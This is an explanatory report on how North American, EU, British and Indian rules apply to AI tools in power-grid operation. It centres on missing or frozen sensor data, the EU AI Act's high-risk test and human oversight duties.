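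Under TOP-001, transmission companies must act to keep their part of the grid reliable, and other companies must follow their instructions unless doing so would be unsafe, illegal or physically impossible. Control-room operators also have the authority to approve planned maintenance of telemetry, monitoring and control equipment. This should prevent IT staff from taking an important tool out of service during a storm. It is less clear whether this authority covers a supplier who replaces a rented AI model overnight without interrupting the service.

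PER-003 requires companies to staff the control-room positions that affect reliability with people who hold a NERC certificate. A company could not give such a position to an AI agent, even if the agent had passed the certification exam, as Choi and colleagues propose. The standard does not stop software from acting under a certified operator's supervision, as automatic generation control has done for decades.

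**Emergency load shedding.** EOP-011 requires transmission companies to have emergency plans, including manual load shedding that works fast enough for the emergency. The plan must limit the overlap between the feeders that operators disconnect by hand and those that serve critical customers or that automatic relays would disconnect. Overlap with the relays' feeders leaves less load for the relays, which are the last defence, to shed. If the relays are supposed to shed 500 MW and operators have already disconnected 200 MW of that load, the relays can shed only 300 MW.

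EOP-011 would apply equally to a reinforcement learning agent's choice of which feeders to disconnect, but it does not require a live measurement of each feeder's net flow. A plan can therefore comply even if it relies on disconnecting feeders that export solar power at noon to reduce load.

NERC's white paper on AI in real-time operations, which includes advice on human factors, is not binding. NERC's *TOP-010-1(i) R3 and IRO-018-1(i) R2*, which covers the quality of analysis, explains that even the guidance NERC endorses for complying with a standard cannot change what the standard requires, and that companies may comply in other ways.

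The standards apply mainly to equipment at 100 kilovolts and above. State regulators oversee most local networks, which have the fewest sensors. None of the four areas above includes a duty to test how a forecasting model performs with missing inputs before using it.

### When EU law treats grid AI as high-risk

A 2017 EU guideline classifies a transmission grid as in an emergency state if essential tools, such as the state estimator, are unavailable for more than 30 minutes, even if every line is within its limits. Like the North American rules, it applies more clearly to a tool that stops working than to one that keeps running but produces wrong answers.

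The EU's 2024 AI Act adds duties specific to AI. Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* gives the legal definition of AI as a system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. This includes a neural network that forecasts demand, but not software that only follows rules written by people. The conventional dispatch program behind California's 2016 incident would therefore probably be outside the Act.

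Most AI systems have few or no duties under the Act. The demanding ones apply to "high-risk" systems, and European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sets three conditions for a grid tool to be one:

- It is intended as a safety component.
- Its job is part of managing or operating the electricity supply.
- The company using it is one that its national government has identified as a critical entity, under a separate EU law on protecting essential services.

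Because of the third condition, the same software can be high-risk at one utility but not at a neighbouring one. Governments may keep the list of critical entities confidential, so a supplier may not know which rules its customer needs to meet. Under the draft, suppliers can choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, and critical entities can demand this in their contracts. A small distribution company that is not on the list would not have to meet these requirements, however few sensors it has.

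A supplier can also exempt a listed system that does only narrow or preparatory work, but must document the reasons. It cannot avoid the rules by splitting a tool into parts, because the draft treats linked components, including AI agents, as one system if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose.

### The new definition of a safety component

European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, amended the AI Act. Under the new definition, a component of a product or AI system is a safety component if it meets either of two tests:

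- **Purpose:** it fulfils a safety function, which means that its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or to property.
- **Failure:** its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property.

The Act already contained the failure test. The amendment adds an explanation of a safety function and leaves the supplier to determine the intended purpose. A new paragraph excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as improving performance, efficiency or convenience. The next paragraph limits that exclusion, so a system whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies.

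An AI tool that looks for the cheapest dispatch probably does not meet the purpose test if its supplier describes it as a way to save money. But it could meet the failure test if a wrong answer could overload a line into a city and nothing else would catch the error. The result depends on the other safeguards as well as on the AI itself.

### The Commission's draft examples

The European Commission published its draft guidelines in May 2026, before the new definition became law. The guidelines focus on whether a tool directly protects the physical integrity of infrastructure. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of its AI Act help desk, lists the same examples for electricity.

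| AI system | High-risk? | Reason in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast for optimising the grid | No | Other systems handle safety |
| Supervised forecast of imbalances, for instance every 15 minutes | No | No direct link to harm |
| Warning of a coming outage, on which operators can act | No | One precaution among several, and not essential |
| Anomaly detector whose findings operators check or engineers use for later improvements | No | It only adds to the information for decisions |
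| Anomaly detector that supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports critical functions |
| Cameras, radar and drone controls that protect a site | Yes | They protect the infrastructure directly |

The two anomaly detectors are hard to tell apart because both search live grid data for unusual patterns and pass the results to people. The difference seems to be that one supports urgent decisions about critical functions, while the other helps staff check data or improve operations later. But operators who check an unusual reading often need the reading for a decision about grid stability, so the same product could fit either description.

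The imbalance forecast example shows how narrow the draft's approach is. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could lead to poor dispatch, affect the grid's stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but it excludes the forecast because the link to harm is indirect. That is defensible while reserve covers the error. It is harder to defend under the failure test if the forecast also determines how much reserve to hold, because one error could then both cause a shortage and leave too little reserve to cover it.

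The Commission points out that a false outage warning does not cause an outage, but it does not consider that a missing warning can contribute to one, as happened in 2003 when FirstEnergy's alarms failed to sound. The draft does classify AI that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water as high-risk, although that AI also only gives a warning.

The draft is also inconsistent about the role of people. Under its general rules, adding human involvement does not change a system's classification, except as evidence that the system's task is narrow or preparatory. Yet several of its electricity examples are excluded partly because a person checks the output or takes the action. A utility that relied on those examples could use its existing human oversight to avoid the rules on human oversight.

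TenneT's GridOptions tool would be a difficult case. Its recommendations affect how power flows through the grid, but its main benefit is lower cost, and operators make the decisions. TenneT also checks the plans with separate software, and the draft says it is relevant whether a backup could prevent the harm. Because the tool uses search and optimisation, a lawyer might first ask whether it is an AI system.

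The guidelines will not settle such cases definitively. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) states that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, and the Florence School of Regulation expected the final version by the end of the year. It does not seem to have appeared by early December.

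### How broad should the definition be?

Eurelectric (2025), the electricity industry's European association, asked the Commission to limit the high-risk category to AI that directly affects safety components in the electricity supply. It argued that including supporting algorithms would add paperwork without improving safety. It also said that documentation and logging could make some projects unprofitable, and that companies without enough staff might have to shut down useful algorithms.

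This argument is strongest for tools with a good fallback. If a utility went back from an accurate solar forecast to a cruder one to avoid paperwork, it would need more reserve, and the grid might be less safe. Logging is a weaker objection because storage is cheap. Documenting and assessing each new version of a model is a more serious burden because it takes staff time.

Critics argue that the definition is too narrow. The Florence School reports that researchers and other interested parties worry about promising uses that the rules don't cover, such as demand-side management, in which software shifts or reduces customers' consumption. One smart charger can do little harm to a grid, but if a faulty signal makes 200,000 chargers start at once, each drawing 7 kW, demand rises by 1,400 MW, more than many large power plants produce.

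The critics' case is stronger where an AI system can affect many plants or customers before a person can react. The industry's concern about paperwork is reasonable for tools that leave more time to react and have an independent fallback. Regulators could judge each tool by how much power a wrong output could move, how quickly, and what would stop it. The law's failure test allows this approach, but the draft examples rely more on each tool's purpose.

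The Act also contains little about who pays after an accident. A separate EU law can make companies liable for certain kinds of damage caused by their defective products, including software. The Florence School notes that this law may not cover damage to the electricity network from a faulty AI system, which would leave the network company to rely on national rules that vary by country.

### What the high-risk rules demand

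The supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, and ignore, override or stop it. They should also remain aware of automation bias, which the Act specifically mentions. The company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

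These duties cover much of what an operator needs, but they would not reveal a frozen substation link, because the Act does not require the person doing the checking to have an independent source of data.

The EU AI Act divides its rules on data between the supplier and the user. Suppliers must check that training and testing data are relevant, representative and as complete and free of errors as possible, and must look for gaps. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults in its operating environment. The user must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. Eurelectric asked the Commission to clarify what "input data" means here. The definition matters when data are fragmented, because a distribution company controls its own meters but not the readings it receives from a neighbouring company.

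Users must keep any system logs under their control for at least six months. The official inquiry into the Iberian blackout took longer than that, so a utility should keep its logs for years. Suppliers must report serious incidents. If the incident is a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, they must report it within two days of learning of it.

Eurelectric also worried that a utility that builds its own AI would have to assess its effects on fundamental rights, in addition to its other duties. The Act already exempts critical infrastructure from that assessment. The draft template for the assessment, published in November 2026 and described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), is therefore of little concern to grid operators.

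### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk rules were due to apply to grid AI from 2 August 2026. The July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A company that follows the official standards will be legally presumed to comply with the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one high-risk AI standard, on quality management, while the others were still in development.

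Once the rules apply, breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, an analysis by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, high-risk systems already in use before the deadline are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities that use such systems must comply by 2 August 2030.

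The exemption covers the type and model of a system, as well as individual copies. If a supplier lawfully installs one copy of a dispatch adviser in November 2027, it can sell the unchanged design to other utilities in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. This suits a physical device that stays the same for years, but an AI model may need retraining every few months, and the amendment does not specify whether new training data count as a significant change of design. A utility might put off a useful update to keep its exemption.

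### Europe's proposal on sharing grid data

The AI Act regulates how companies use data to build high-risk systems, but it gives no one a right to obtain grid data. On 17 July 2026, the Commission proposed to address this by changing the EU's electricity market law. According to the Florence School, transmission and distribution companies would have to set up a common framework for exchanging grid data, with help from ENTSO-E and its counterpart for local networks. Researchers and developers could use the data to build and test tools for operating the grid, including AI.

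The proposal would oblige the companies to create the framework, but the exchange would be voluntary. A company worried about confidentiality could presumably still withhold the records developers need most, such as those of unusual failures. The European Parliament and member states would have to approve the proposal before it became law.

Shared archives would help with fragmented training data and let developers test a state estimator on several real networks instead of on simulations. But the archives would not show an operator the current output of rooftop panels on a neighbouring network.

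### Guidance and disclosure in Britain and the United States

In May 2025 Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, published guidance on the ethical use of AI. Ofgem asks energy companies to aim for AI that is safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable, and advises them on governance, risk assessment and staff skills. The guidance creates no new legal duties, but Ofgem can still act against a company whose AI causes it to break its licence or existing law. This approach can adapt quickly to new technology, but Ofgem's clearest grounds for action arise only after something has gone wrong.

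The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published guidance in December 2025 with Australian, British, Canadian and other partner agencies. It covers AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as substations and power plants. The guidance has four principles: understand the AI, decide whether the task needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and safe ways to fail. It advises against letting language models make safety decisions.

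CISA's advice fits the problem of incomplete data better than most AI rules do, because it treats the AI as one part of a physical control system that must be able to run without the AI. But the advice is voluntary, so utilities can ignore it unless a contract or a regulator requires the same precautions.

In September 2026, New York's utility regulator issued a binding order that requires utilities to describe all their uses of AI. From the answers, the state could compile the inventory that American regulators have lacked and learn whether several utilities depend on the same supplier or model. An inventory does not by itself limit what an AI system may do. To judge the risk, the regulator would also need to know which data each system uses and what replaces the system when those data fail.

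### India's rules for a grid with poor data

India's rules address missing data more directly than AI. Its 2023 grid code requires power plants, transmission companies and other large users of the grid to send live measurements and switch positions to the control rooms, which India calls load despatch centres. State centres must forecast demand over periods from the same day to a year, and calculate and publish their forecast errors. These duties apply whether or not a centre uses AI.

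Publishing forecast errors gives forecasters a reason to improve, but on a rationed grid it can reward a centre for predicting the rationed load instead of demand. The Central Electricity Authority's guidelines on unrestricted demand address this problem, but checking a forecast of unrestricted demand requires a record of the demand the grid did not serve.

Enforcement is also weaker in India than in North America. The Electricity Act of 2003 set the general penalty for breaking its rules at up to 100,000 rupees, or a little over $1,000, plus up to 6,000 rupees for each day the violation continues. This is much less than a large company would spend on instruments and data links for a single substation, so regulators need other means of pressure, such as deciding which costs a company may recover from its customers. India's national AI guidelines, published in November 2025, are voluntary.

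Strict data rules can also be impossible to meet at first. If a regulator banned forecasts with missing inputs, a utility with unreliable data links might have no forecast on most days. Rules for such a grid should set priorities, such as live readings from the largest substations within two years, and require a conservative fallback until the readings arrive.

### One frozen meter under different rules

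If a substation's data stop updating, an AI adviser might recommend a dispatch that would overload a line. The table lists the binding duties most directly relevant to this error.

| Place | Binding duty | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| United States and most of Canada | Show operators the quality of live data | How old a reading may be, and how the adviser must respond |
| European Union, from December 2027 | If the adviser is high-risk, make it resilient to faulty inputs and allow operators to override it | Whether it is high-risk, and what happens with older systems |
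| Great Britain | Meet existing licence and safety duties | How to test or supervise AI in particular |
| India | Send live measurements to the control room | How an AI adviser must handle readings that are wrong |

None of these duties specifically requires a utility to freeze a substation's readings in a test and see what the advisory software recommends. A regulator could require that test without deciding whether the software counts as AI, and the test would also apply to a conventional dispatch program.
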